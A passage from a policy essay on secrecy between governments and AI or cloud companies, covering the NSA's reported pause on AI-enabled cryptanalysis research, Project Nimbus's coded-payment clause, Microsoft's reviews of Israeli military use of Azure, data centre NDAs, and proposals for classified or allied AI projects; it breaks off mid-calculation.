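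Outsiders don't know how long secrecy will keep others from finding the same attack. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones. The unreleased models that found the weaknesses may be further ahead, and a less capable model might never find the attack. But officials should probably plan for secrecy to provide months of protection rather than decades.

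The people at risk have received only a partial warning. Everyone now knows they should upgrade, and some large companies learned more in private. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery. But a hospital with a small technical staff cannot tell which of its systems to convert first. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST, not the NSA, speaking publicly for the government.

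Neither the government nor the companies have announced an end date. Without one, nobody can hold them to a schedule, and the companies could go on withholding the algorithms' names after the danger has passed. They could instead name the weak algorithms soon, so that organisations can set priorities, and publish the methods later, once the most important systems have switched to other algorithms.

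Anthropic had just handled a less dangerous finding more openly. On November 30 it published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the new standards, after sharing it with the government and a group of outside cryptographers. The quantum attack it described would need far more computing power than anyone has, so publishing it carried little risk. The company could not safely have published an attack on working systems, but it could have let a similar outside group check whether the official description of the danger was fair.

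### An agency that protects codes and breaks them

The NSA protects government communications and also tries to read those of other countries. A weakness in widely used encryption threatens the first job and helps with the second. Soghoian told Reuters that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". He also asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

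The suspicion has a precedent. The NSA had subverted Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating random numbers, so that supposedly secure communications were easy to decrypt. Edward Snowden's leaks exposed this in 2013, according to the abstract of *Dueling Over DUAL_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022). The discovery strengthened some governments' and companies' desire to develop their own standards, according to the same abstract, which Schneier quotes in *On the Subversion of NIST by the NSA* (2022).

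In December 2026, the NSA told people to abandon the vulnerable methods, sooner than even the companies expected, VandeHei reported. An agency that mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason to stay silent. Soghoian, a critic, concedes that the NSA has been the most useful source of technical information. But officials could sincerely want Americans to upgrade and still welcome a long delay before foreign targets learn exactly what to replace.

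The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is meant to weigh these interests, though Soghoian argues that it favours secrecy. Under its charter, agreements with private partners may also restrict what the government can disclose. A confidentiality agreement with an AI developer could therefore keep a finding out of the normal process. No official has said whether the 2026 discoveries went through it.

The companies also benefit from the arrangement. They gain time to convert their own systems, keep valuable methods from competitors, and receive official backing. The White House shared their joint statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called their cooperation with the government essential. This support was useful to Anthropic, which was still fighting the Pentagon's supply chain designation in court. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how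 impressive the discoveries are.

The missing dates look like mutual shielding. If the companies published them, the public could work out how long the government waited before its warning and whether the delay was reasonable. Withholding them protects officials from that scrutiny. The companies may have an innocent reason, since the dates could help a rival identify the model that made the discovery. But publishing only the months, without naming the model, would probably let the public judge the delay without revealing much.

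### The proposed rules

The NSA is considering three kinds of restriction, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking research.
- Developers would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

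The NSA has shared its proposals with AI companies but has not published them. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised stronger safeguards against users who try to develop new attacks, so the last restriction may already be partly in place.

The clearance requirement would be the biggest change. The government often demands clearances for secret work it pays for, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Many of the companies' researchers are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get an American clearance, so they could lose access even to their own work. The classification order normally does not cover research a company funds itself. But if a cleared team worked closely with the NSA, officials could argue that the order applied because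 the government controlled the results. Team members could then face prosecution for describing a dangerous ability of their own company's model.

In a podcast broadcast on December 6, Sam Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how the work proceeds and who sees it. He described encryption as something of a special case. His argument is persuasive on publication, because one company's decision to release an attack could harm people everywhere. However, it does not settle whether the NSA, which has an interest in reading other countries' messages, should be the agency that decides.

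Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, distinguishes caution about publishing from restrictions on research (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She welcomes closer coordination between developers, security agencies and academics, and accepts that dangerous findings may need to stay private while people prepare. But she argues that people come to trust encryption because it survives attacks, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument does not depend on it.

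Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work. A pause would keep the companies from developing new attacks that could be stolen, an advantage that Goldwasser's argument does not fully address. The choice depends largely on whether adversaries are more likely to copy American discoveries or to make their own. A pause protects everyone if adversaries would mostly copy, but it deprives defenders of early warning if adversaries would find the same weaknesses anyway.

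A blanket pause would be harder to justify than one limited to older encryption. Chen's reported warning to OpenAI staff covered lattice problems as well as the mathematics behind RSA and elliptic curves. Organisations worldwide are being told to adopt lattice-based standards, and the most capable models may be the best way to check them. If those standards have a serious flaw, finding it before organisations finish installing them would be far cheaper.

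Wheatley cites a source who said Anthropic's researchers were privately very frustrated by the pause. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts have argued that research controls would harm national security.

### Earlier American controls on cryptography

The NSA and a technology company had shared a secret about code-breaking long before. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for government and business, with the NSA's involvement. Bernstein (2022) recalls in *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards* that Walter Tuchman, an IBM designer, insisted in 1978 that the agency "did not dictate a single wire". In 1994 another designer, Don Coppersmith, revealed that by 1974 IBM had discovered a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. IBM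 strengthened the cipher against it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the method secret. Academic researchers independently discovered the method and published it around 1990.

That secrecy protected users of the IBM cipher, but for some 15 years designers of other ciphers didn't know about an attack they needed to resist. The 2026 findings put more people at risk, because the weak encryption is already in use and its owners have to replace it.

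Around 1980 the NSA tried to influence academic research more openly. Its officials worried that papers on cryptography would help foreign governments, while researchers feared censorship. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended voluntary review. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication but could refuse any changes it requested. An advisory committee that included outsiders could consider disputes. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, opposed even voluntary review as an unnecessary restraint on research.

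The NSA's proposed first look resembles that review, but the older scheme had public terms and left the final decision to the author. The 2026 proposals are unpublished, and nobody has described a way to appeal. Control may be more practical now than in 1980, when any mathematician with a new idea could threaten a cipher. The recent discoveries came from a few companies with expensive computers and unreleased models. Control will become less practical as other developers catch up.

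In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Companies often sold foreign customers versions with 40-bit keys, and a machine that tries a billion keys a second can test every possible 40-bit key in about 18 minutes. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program, and judges agreed that its source code was protected speech. The government relaxed most of the controls by 2000, as foreign products spread and American companies complained of lost sales.

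The export rules also weakened security at home. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak keys of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them. The proposed limits on AI users carry a similar risk, because a bank or software company testing its own encryption needs much the same help from a model as an attacker does.

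## Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon

American agencies and AI developers mostly rely on general secrecy law, sometimes strengthened by contractual promises. Israel reportedly wrote much more specific secrecy duties into the contract for Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply the Israeli state with cloud computing and AI. The companies signed the $1.2 billion deal in 2021 for an initial seven years. Ministries, security services and military units can use it to move their data onto Google's and Amazon's servers, including those in large data centres the two companies built in Israel.

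Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from leaks. On October 29, 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation based on Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, and on people familiar with the negotiations. +972's article, which The Wire republished, describes two unusual demands. The companies must secretly tell Israel when they have given its data to a foreign authority under a gag order that forbids them to tell Israel. They also may not restrict how Israel uses their products.

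### The coded payments

The officials who drafted the contract worried that a foreign court might order Google or Amazon to give Israel's data to police or prosecutors, for instance in an investigation of abuses against Palestinians. Keeping the data in Israel would not prevent this, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets law enforcement agencies demand data from American providers even when the servers are abroad.

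The contract's answer is a signal disguised as a payment, which it calls "special compensation". It reportedly works like this:

1. A foreign authority obtains Israeli data from one of the companies and forbids the company to tell Israel.
2. Within 24 hours of handing over the data, the company pays Israel a four-digit sum in shekels, made up of the country's international dialling code followed by zeros.
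3. If the company concludes that the gag order forbids it to reveal even the country, it pays 100,000 shekels (about $30,000) instead.

The dialling code for the United States is 1, so the company would pay 1,000 shekels after an American demand. Different codes remain distinct when zeros are added, because no country's code is the beginning of another's. But some countries share a code, so a payment of 1,000 shekels could also indicate a Canadian demand.

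The payment would not show Israel which data the company had handed over, and it would arrive too late to stop the transfer. But Israeli officials could then complain to the other government, warn people under investigation or move the rest of the data. Even the 100,000-shekel payment would reveal that the company had handed over data under a secret demand, which is often what a gag order is meant to hide.

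Israeli officials noted that their demands "might collide" with American law and that the companies might then have to break either the law or the contract. Legal experts, including several former American prosecutors, told The Guardian that the arrangement was highly unusual and could violate the duty to keep a demand for data secret. Others thought it might comply with the letter of the law but not its spirit. The stricter view seems more persuasive, since a payment whose meaning both sides know informs the customer just as an email would. There is no public evidence that either company has sent such a payment. If one did, it would be evading one government's secrecy order to protect another government from investigation, which would be an unusual form of mutual shielding.

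### The denials

Google said it was "false" to imply that it had been involved in illegal activity and "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal duties. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations under binding orders. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law "baseless".

None of these statements denies that the contract contains the clause. Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted, and neither company would say whether it had used the code. Amazon's statement could be true even if the company signed the clause, as long as it never set up a way to carry the clause out. The leaked documents are therefore fairly strong evidence of what the companies agreed to, but they don't show what the companies did afterwards.

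The ministry confirmed that "stringent contractual obligations" bind both companies, but it refused to disclose "private commercial terms". Amazon said that it does not discuss its relationship with customers without their consent, which in practice gives Israel a veto over what Amazon says about the contract.

### A ban on suspending service

According to the leaked documents, the contract bars Google and Amazon from cutting off Israel's access, even if they change their policies or Israel breaches their terms of service. A company that did so would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials wanted this protection because they expected employees, shareholders and human rights groups to press the companies to withdraw. A Finance Ministry analysis lists only three limits on Israel's use of the services: it must not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the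 technology.

Israel's interest in continuity is reasonable, because a government that moves its records to a foreign company's servers needs to know that the company cannot suddenly cut off its access. The Pentagon had a similar worry about depending on Anthropic. But a contract could meet this need by guaranteeing a long notice period and help with moving the data, without letting the customer break the supplier's rules indefinitely.

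The ban matters for AI policy because cloud companies enforce their rules mainly by suspending customers. Google's and Amazon's acceptable use policies prohibit customers from violating other people's legal rights or causing serious harm. If the companies cannot suspend a customer who does these things, they can do little more than object. The same would apply to any stricter AI policy they adopted later. It is less clear whether a built-in safeguard, such as a model that refuses certain requests, would count as a forbidden restriction.

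Google has repeatedly said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. The Intercept (2024) found that the contract instead uses "adjusted" terms, which Google and the Israeli government drafted together. According to an Israeli government memo, the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their terms to the contract. Google's statement could be literally true if it refers to the adjusted version, but most readers would take it to mean the policy on Google's website. The differences between the two versions are still unknown.

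Four months before Google signed the contract, its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned that customers might use its cloud services to violate human rights, including in the West Bank, according to a New York Times report in the Deccan Herald. A confidential Google report obtained by The Intercept (2025) acknowledged that the company would be unable to fully monitor or prevent harmful uses, and that the contract could oblige it to obstruct other countries' criminal investigations. In the Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel*, the legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that this "flies against the whole idea of due diligence", which UN principles expect of companies.

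The plans included a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the state and could not share it with Google. A team member could learn of a use that violates Google's policies but be legally barred from telling the executives responsible for enforcing them.

### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft also sold cloud and AI services to the Israeli military, but under separate contracts on its standard terms. Google and Amazon reportedly won Nimbus over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept Israel's conditions.

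In the spring of 2025, after employees and others raised concerns about press reports, Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to establish more of the facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Defence Ministry had broken the company's terms. It acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own machines, and that it had no view of the ministry's operations on a government cloud that other companies supplied.

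On August 6, The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis from a human rights institute, identifies the unit as Unit 8200, part of military intelligence. Three people from the unit told reporters that the recordings helped plan airstrikes and justify arrests. Nine days after the report, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

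Microsoft did not look at the recordings in this review either, because it had promised customers not to open their content. Investigators relied on the company's own records, such as accounts, emails and messages. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

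A supplier can tell from billing records that a customer stores an enormous amount of data, but not that the data are intercepted phone calls. Smith did not state outright in his memo that the unit broke Microsoft's terms. Microsoft later explained that it had given the ministry a chance to show that its use was permitted. This is a practical way for a supplier to enforce its rules when it can see little of how a customer uses its service, because it can act on strong indirect evidence and leave the customer to explain.

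The first review may have failed partly because employees withheld information. According to IHRB, some of Microsoft's engineers in Israel were veterans of Unit 8200 and worked directly with it to adapt Azure, and senior executives came to suspect that staff there had concealed information when questioned. Some may have been protecting the unit or themselves, and others may have been legally unable to answer. Microsoft has since promised to review how it manages employees' security clearances in some foreign countries, which suggests it saw government secrecy among its employees as part of the problem.

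### Why the outcomes differed

| | Google and Amazon, according to the leaks | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | A contract that overrides the companies' own policies | Standard terms of service |
| Power to suspend service | None, even after a breach | Yes, and Microsoft used it |
| Location of the data in question | Largely Israel | Partly the Netherlands |
| Sight of the customer's use | Amazon says it has none; Google expected to have little | Business records, but not content |
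| Response to the 2025 reports | Denied breaking the law | Opened a second review and disabled some services |

The contracts probably explain a good deal of why only Microsoft acted, since it could withdraw services without breaking its agreement. Limited visibility alone does not explain it, because none of the three companies could see much of what the military was doing. The location of the servers also mattered. IHRB reports that having them in Europe exposed Microsoft to European Union law, which alarmed the company, so it might have been slower to act if the recordings had been in Israel.

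Journalists gave Microsoft a specific allegation to check against its own records, which its first review had lacked. Those records showed how much storage the ministry was using, while people inside the unit knew what the recordings contained. This kind of oversight depends on luck, because it requires someone inside a secretive military unit to talk to a reporter.

The effect of employee pressure is harder to judge. IHRB concludes that journalism and the legal review prompted Microsoft's action, not criticism from its staff. The timing of the second review is consistent with this, since Microsoft announced it shortly before protesters set up an encampment at its headquarters. But employees' concerns had helped prompt the first review, and Smith addressed his decision to them. Google's employees have protested against Nimbus for years. Fortune (2022) reported that one of them, Ariel Koren,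 had left, and that she was one of several workers who said Google had sidelined or fired them for speaking out. Israel had written the ban on suspension partly to withstand such campaigns. Employees may persuade executives that a customer is misusing a product, but the executives also need the contractual right to stop supplying it.

Microsoft's withdrawal may have changed little for the people whose calls the unit had recorded. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Israel planned to move the data to Amazon, whose contract reportedly rules out a similar suspension. An Israeli security official said the military would suffer no operational damage, according to an Associated Press story in SecurityWeek. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the work from moving to the military's many other Azure subscriptions.

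### Developments in 2026

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, was "stepping down". The National (2026) quoted a company statement praising the subsidiary's growth under him. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that he left after an investigation into the subsidiary's work with the Defence Ministry, and that Microsoft had put Microsoft France in charge of the subsidiary. On May 7, EFF, Amnesty International and other groups had asked the company to publish its findings.

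By early June, Microsoft had published *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, but not Covington's full report. The summary confirmed the findings of the previous September, and Microsoft promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts. Employees can now anonymously report concerns about how the company's technology is used. The Decoder points out that the summary does not mention the departures in Israel and that nobody had examined what the stored data contained. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. In August, a year after the encampment, organisers were still calling on the company to cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

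The withdrawal may also have unintentionally hindered a criminal case in the United States. In October, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that Microsoft's restrictions were complicating the prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the attacks of October 7, 2023. He had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors were using as evidence.

The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported in October that a group of employees at Google's AI division, DeepMind, had resigned in a new protest against sales of AI for military use. They argued that oversight of such uses was inadequate and that colleagues were afraid criticising the sales would damage their careers.

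In November, The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud early in the Gaza war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. The Guardian cited leaked documents and military sources. The military wanted to use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, for facial recognition. The New York Times had earlier reported that commercial facial recognition sometimes misidentified civilians in Gaza as terrorists. A supplier that learned of such errors could warn the customer or improve the product.

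Amazon replied that it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud, and the Israeli military said it does not comment on contracts related to operational needs. But the military department responsible had reportedly notified Amazon of the upload in early 2024. If so, Amazon knew roughly what the military planned to do, even if it never saw a photograph, and could have asked how the military would check a match before acting on it.

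## National computing projects and proposals for a joint AI project

Large data centres like the ones Google and Amazon built for Israel are hard to hide because they can cover hundreds of acres and use as much electricity as a city. The developer and the authorities that help it can still conceal which company will use the site, how much power and water it needs, how many chips it holds and what tax breaks the owner gets. They can also conceal how the owner protects the site and which models it trains there. Some of these facts would help a thief or saboteur, but others mainly concern what the public pays.

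### Agreements with local officials

In Virginia, the sociologist Eric Bonds and a student, Viktor Newby, sent public records requests to every locality with an existing or proposed data centre. They found that 25 of the 31 localities had at least one non-disclosure agreement with a data centre company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. They counted localities rather than projects, so the figure does not show what share of projects the agreements cover. Uphaus (2024) reported in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that the agreements often conceal a project's size and its demand for energy and water, and sometimes the company's name.

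Applied Digital, a Texas developer, is building a $3.6 billion data center campus in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, that will draw 300 megawatts in its first phase. At least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal signed non-disclosure agreements, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). The board approved the project in April 2026 at a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. At a town hall in June, officials and company representatives said that a study had found the environmental impact would be negligible, but that they would not release it.

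Developers and officials give several reasons for this secrecy. A company comparing sites does not want competing towns to know which properties it is considering. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, said companies would not negotiate without confidentiality. Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, cited securities law, because an official who knows about an unannounced campus could unwittingly break insider trading rules. These are good reasons for brief secrecy, but not for keeping the terms from residents until after the vote.

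Nearby West Feliciana Parish attracted a $10 billion data centre without a secrecy agreement. The parish published the water and power agreements, land appraisals and signed contract on its website. This case shows that secrecy is not always necessary, although other developers might not accept the same conditions.

Company confidentiality can also hide an official decision. The Western Virginia Water Authority agreed to supply a data centre, then redacted the amount of water from the contracts it gave a local news outlet, the Roanoke Rambler. The authority said the figure was proprietary and that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement, according to the radio station WVTF (2026). The Rambler sued. This is mutual shielding, because the company's claim to confidentiality kept residents from learning how much water a public body had promised.

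In March 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal sought similar information in his *Letters from Ranking Member Blumenthal to Public Utility Commissions*, which asked the commissions for agreements that restrict disclosure of data centres' energy use, water access and strain on infrastructure. *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) reports that legislators in more than a dozen states proposed bans on non-disclosure agreements, but by late August only Delaware's legislature had passed a data centre transparency measure.

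Companies have moved faster than most legislatures to limit nondisclosure agreements with local governments. Microsoft said in March that it would stop using them. Amazon followed in October and OpenAI in November, although OpenAI kept narrow protections for confidential business information. Saxena (2026) points out in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* that the pledges do not always cover partners and contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still relies on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. Officials may also keep projects secret without an agreement. A Wisconsin Watch investigation, which WPR carried, found agreements in four of seven large projects in the state, but officials had kept the other three quiet too.

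### The Genesis Mission and the national laboratories

The Genesis Mission is a US Department of Energy programme that aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The White House launched it in November 2025. It draws on the supercomputers and scientific data of the national laboratories, some of which also design and maintain nuclear weapons.

The public knows more about what companies are contributing than about what they will get in return. In October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). These totals do not show whether a company may train its commercial models on government data, or who owns a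 discovery its model helps make. President Trump's order creating the mission told the department to set policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, so officials expected some commercial secrecy from the start. Laboratories can also withhold some joint results under the cooperative research statute.

The laboratories already use frontier models for sensitive work. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. CSIS notes that public plans for such partnerships state only broad ambitions, and it calls for clear operating rules.

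CSIS also gives a good reason for keeping some details secret. Classified weapons systems are on closed networks, but AI companies and laboratory scientists may share less protected systems nearby. A thief looking for commercial AI secrets could find information about nuclear work there. American officials might also mistake the theft for spying on nuclear weapons and retaliate more strongly. These risks justify hiding network layouts and access procedures, but not the terms on which a company can profit from public data.

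It also does not justify hiding the budget. News reports alleged that the office of Darío Gil, the official in charge of Genesis, was diverting research funds to the mission. Gil pushed back when asked about the department's science budget in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Publishing detailed accounts could settle most of this dispute without revealing anything about a model or a weapon.

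### Stargate in the United Arab Emirates

Agreements between states can be harder to examine because they involve another government's wishes. In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI data centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project on that campus, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

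The announcements gave the location, the planned capacity and the main companies. The Emirates also promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home, and to prevent the diversion of American technology. The governments disclosed less about how they would prevent diversion. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, complained that month that it was unclear how the Gulf states would keep the chips from China.

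The number of chips became public in stages. In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In November, the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or their equivalent, to G42. The department said G42 had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but its announcement did not specify them.

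American export law limits what more the public can learn. Officials must keep the information in licence applications confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. This protects a company's commercial details, but it also hides much of the evidence for the government's decision. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee can still demand the information. The classification order also presumes that unauthorised disclosure of information a foreign government gave in confidence would damage national security. Officials can therefore classify information the Emirates gave them in confidence more easily than comparable information from an American company.

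### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, three days after he signed the order on reviewing frontier models, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. The government may help them in several ways:

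- sharing intelligence about threats
- running joint exercises in which experts attack AI systems to find weaknesses
- helping to vet staff
- improving the physical and cyber security of data centres
- supporting security research that companies cannot do alone

The memorandum mentions distillation, in which someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on its answers. In April the White House had accused China of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). A distiller can use an ordinary customer account, so hiding a data centre's location or security plans does not stop it. Companies have to detect and block suspicious accounts, and may need to share information about them.

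In other provisions, Trump ordered a plan for high-security AI computing facilities and a range for testing AI in national security work. He also told the energy secretary to develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This risk was one of the Pentagon's concerns in its dispute with Anthropic.

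The memorandum is public, but Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days and did not require agencies to publish the terms of their security partnerships. Some of those terms should stay secret, but the public could safely know which companies take part, what the government spends on them and whether a company that accepts help must report safety failures in return. Government help with vetting would make it harder for a spy to get a job at a developer, but employees might be less willing to criticise a project if officials had a say in whether they could work on it.

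### Separating security from public cost

| Information | What could help a thief or saboteur | What the public could usually know |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Detailed building plans | The location and size, before officials vote |
| Customer | The identity of a secret government user | The company responsible for the site |
| Power and water | Weak points in the supply | Total demand and who pays for upgrades |
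| Chips | Delivery dates and routes | Approximate totals, and whether anyone checks for diversion |
| Subsidies | Almost nothing | The full value and conditions |
| Security terms | Guard routines, network layouts and known weaknesses | The standard that applies and who audits it |
| Models trained there | Weights and training methods | Serious risks, test results and the safeguards in place |

The figure for power use is harder to classify because it can be used to estimate computing capacity. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, used 1.5 kilowatts (an invented figure), the first phase of the Louisiana campus could run about 200,000 chips. A rival might want to know this, but it could often make a similar estimate from satellite images of the cooling equipment and electrical substations, whereas residents need the official figure to judge the effect on their bills.

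Disclosure rules for data centres would probably not cover information about the models, which matters most for safety. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as the systems are in service. Outsiders could then know a data centre's exact power use without knowing that a dangerous model was running there.

### A US-led allied project

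Some researchers think governments should go further and build frontier AI jointly with companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted online in 2025), Belfield explores a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and leading Western companies. The partners would share the cost of very large computing clusters and combine frontier training in one project. Allies and companies could object or leave, but the US government would probably make the final decisions. Belfield's main model is the F-35 fighter programme, which he notes is notorious for delays and rising costs.

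His security demands are strict. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would run their physical, cyber and staff security. He uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, on which the top two levels are meant to resist determined attacks by states. When he wrote the paper, no company had reached the third. Reaching the top levels could require these changes:

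- Staff might need a particular citizenship, and would undergo checks on their finances, drug use and personal relationships.
- They might need permission to attend a scientific conference abroad.
- They would work in sealed, windowless rooms without personal devices or ordinary office chat programs.

Belfield expects such rules to slow research and make it harder to recruit and keep staff. He doubts that companies would adopt them unless the government required their competitors to do the same.

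In his judgement, an allied project would be worse than a purely national one for security, but better for safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse. He argues that partners would demand information before they invested, and would have to tell each other when a large training run was due, how much computing power it would use and what data it would train on. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was much more closed. Its leaders hid its funding from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president.

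Partners in a joint project may share more with each other without releasing more to the public. If every partner can veto a release, each new member makes publication harder. Suppose five partners would each release 60% of the project's records, and their choices are independent. All five would agree to release about 8% of the records (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). Their choices would probably overlap more than this, which would raise the figure, but a project with many partners still needs a rule that stops one of them from blocking everything.

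Belfield himself warns that secrecy can prevent people from checking facts and policy choices. He cites American Cold War panics over supposed bomber and missile gaps, and the Soviet fear of falling behind in biological weapons. Secrecy contributed to these fears, which encouraged arms races. In an AI project, officials might overestimate a rival's progress and cut short their own safety tests. Belfield suggests encouraging internal debate, protecting whistleblowers and ensuring strong oversight by Congress and the courts. Internal debate is the weakest of these protections, since the project's managers can ignore it.

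### The Atomic Energy Act as a model

A joint project could keep its own research secret, but people outside it could still publish similar work. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether Congress could let officials classify AI research wherever it takes place. Its precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, under which nuclear weapons information can be secret from the moment someone produces it, even without government money. A similar law for AI would remove the ownership condition that keeps most company-funded research outside the classification system.

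The argument for such a law is that research can spread a dangerous ability even if nobody releases a model. A published training method might let a hostile group with modest resources build what previously only a large company could. Mark and Scher point to physicists who withheld papers around the start of the Second World War, before the government required it. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had rejected graphite because of faulty measurements and turned to heavy water, which they could not get enough of.

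The graphite example also shows a drawback of secrecy, because withholding a result leaves other people's mistakes uncorrected. This was useful when those people were building a bomb for Nazi Germany, but it would be harmful if independent researchers believed a safety method worked when a classified experiment had shown that it failed.

The First Amendment limits Congress's power to ban the publication of research. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat such a ban as a "classic prior restraint", meaning the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, so to defend one, the government must show that publication threatens public safety in a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" way. A paper that gives complete instructions for a catastrophic attack might meet this test, but one that makes training slightly cheaper probably would not, even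 if many such papers together created a serious danger.

Restrictions on releasing models would be easier to defend. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The rulings that protected Daniel Bernstein's encryption code are not binding, and the legal status of software is still unsettled. Congress would probably have to pass new legislation in either case, since judges are reluctant to let agencies claim such large powers under old laws.

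In 1979 a federal judge applied the Atomic Energy Act to bar *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer had relied largely on public sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. The case suggests that a judge may accept a ban when the danger seems grave enough, but that the ban will fail if other people can work out the secret. AI research is especially hard to keep secret this way because many companies and universities in different countries study the same problems.

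### Stronger security against fewer critics

Tight security could prevent irreversible harm if an adversary is close to copying a dangerous model. But it gives little protection against a model that is dangerous even when only its owner has it, and rules meant to keep out spies also exclude many of the people who might notice the danger.

A simple calculation shows what this could cost. If *n* reviewers each have an independent chance *q* of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

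1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

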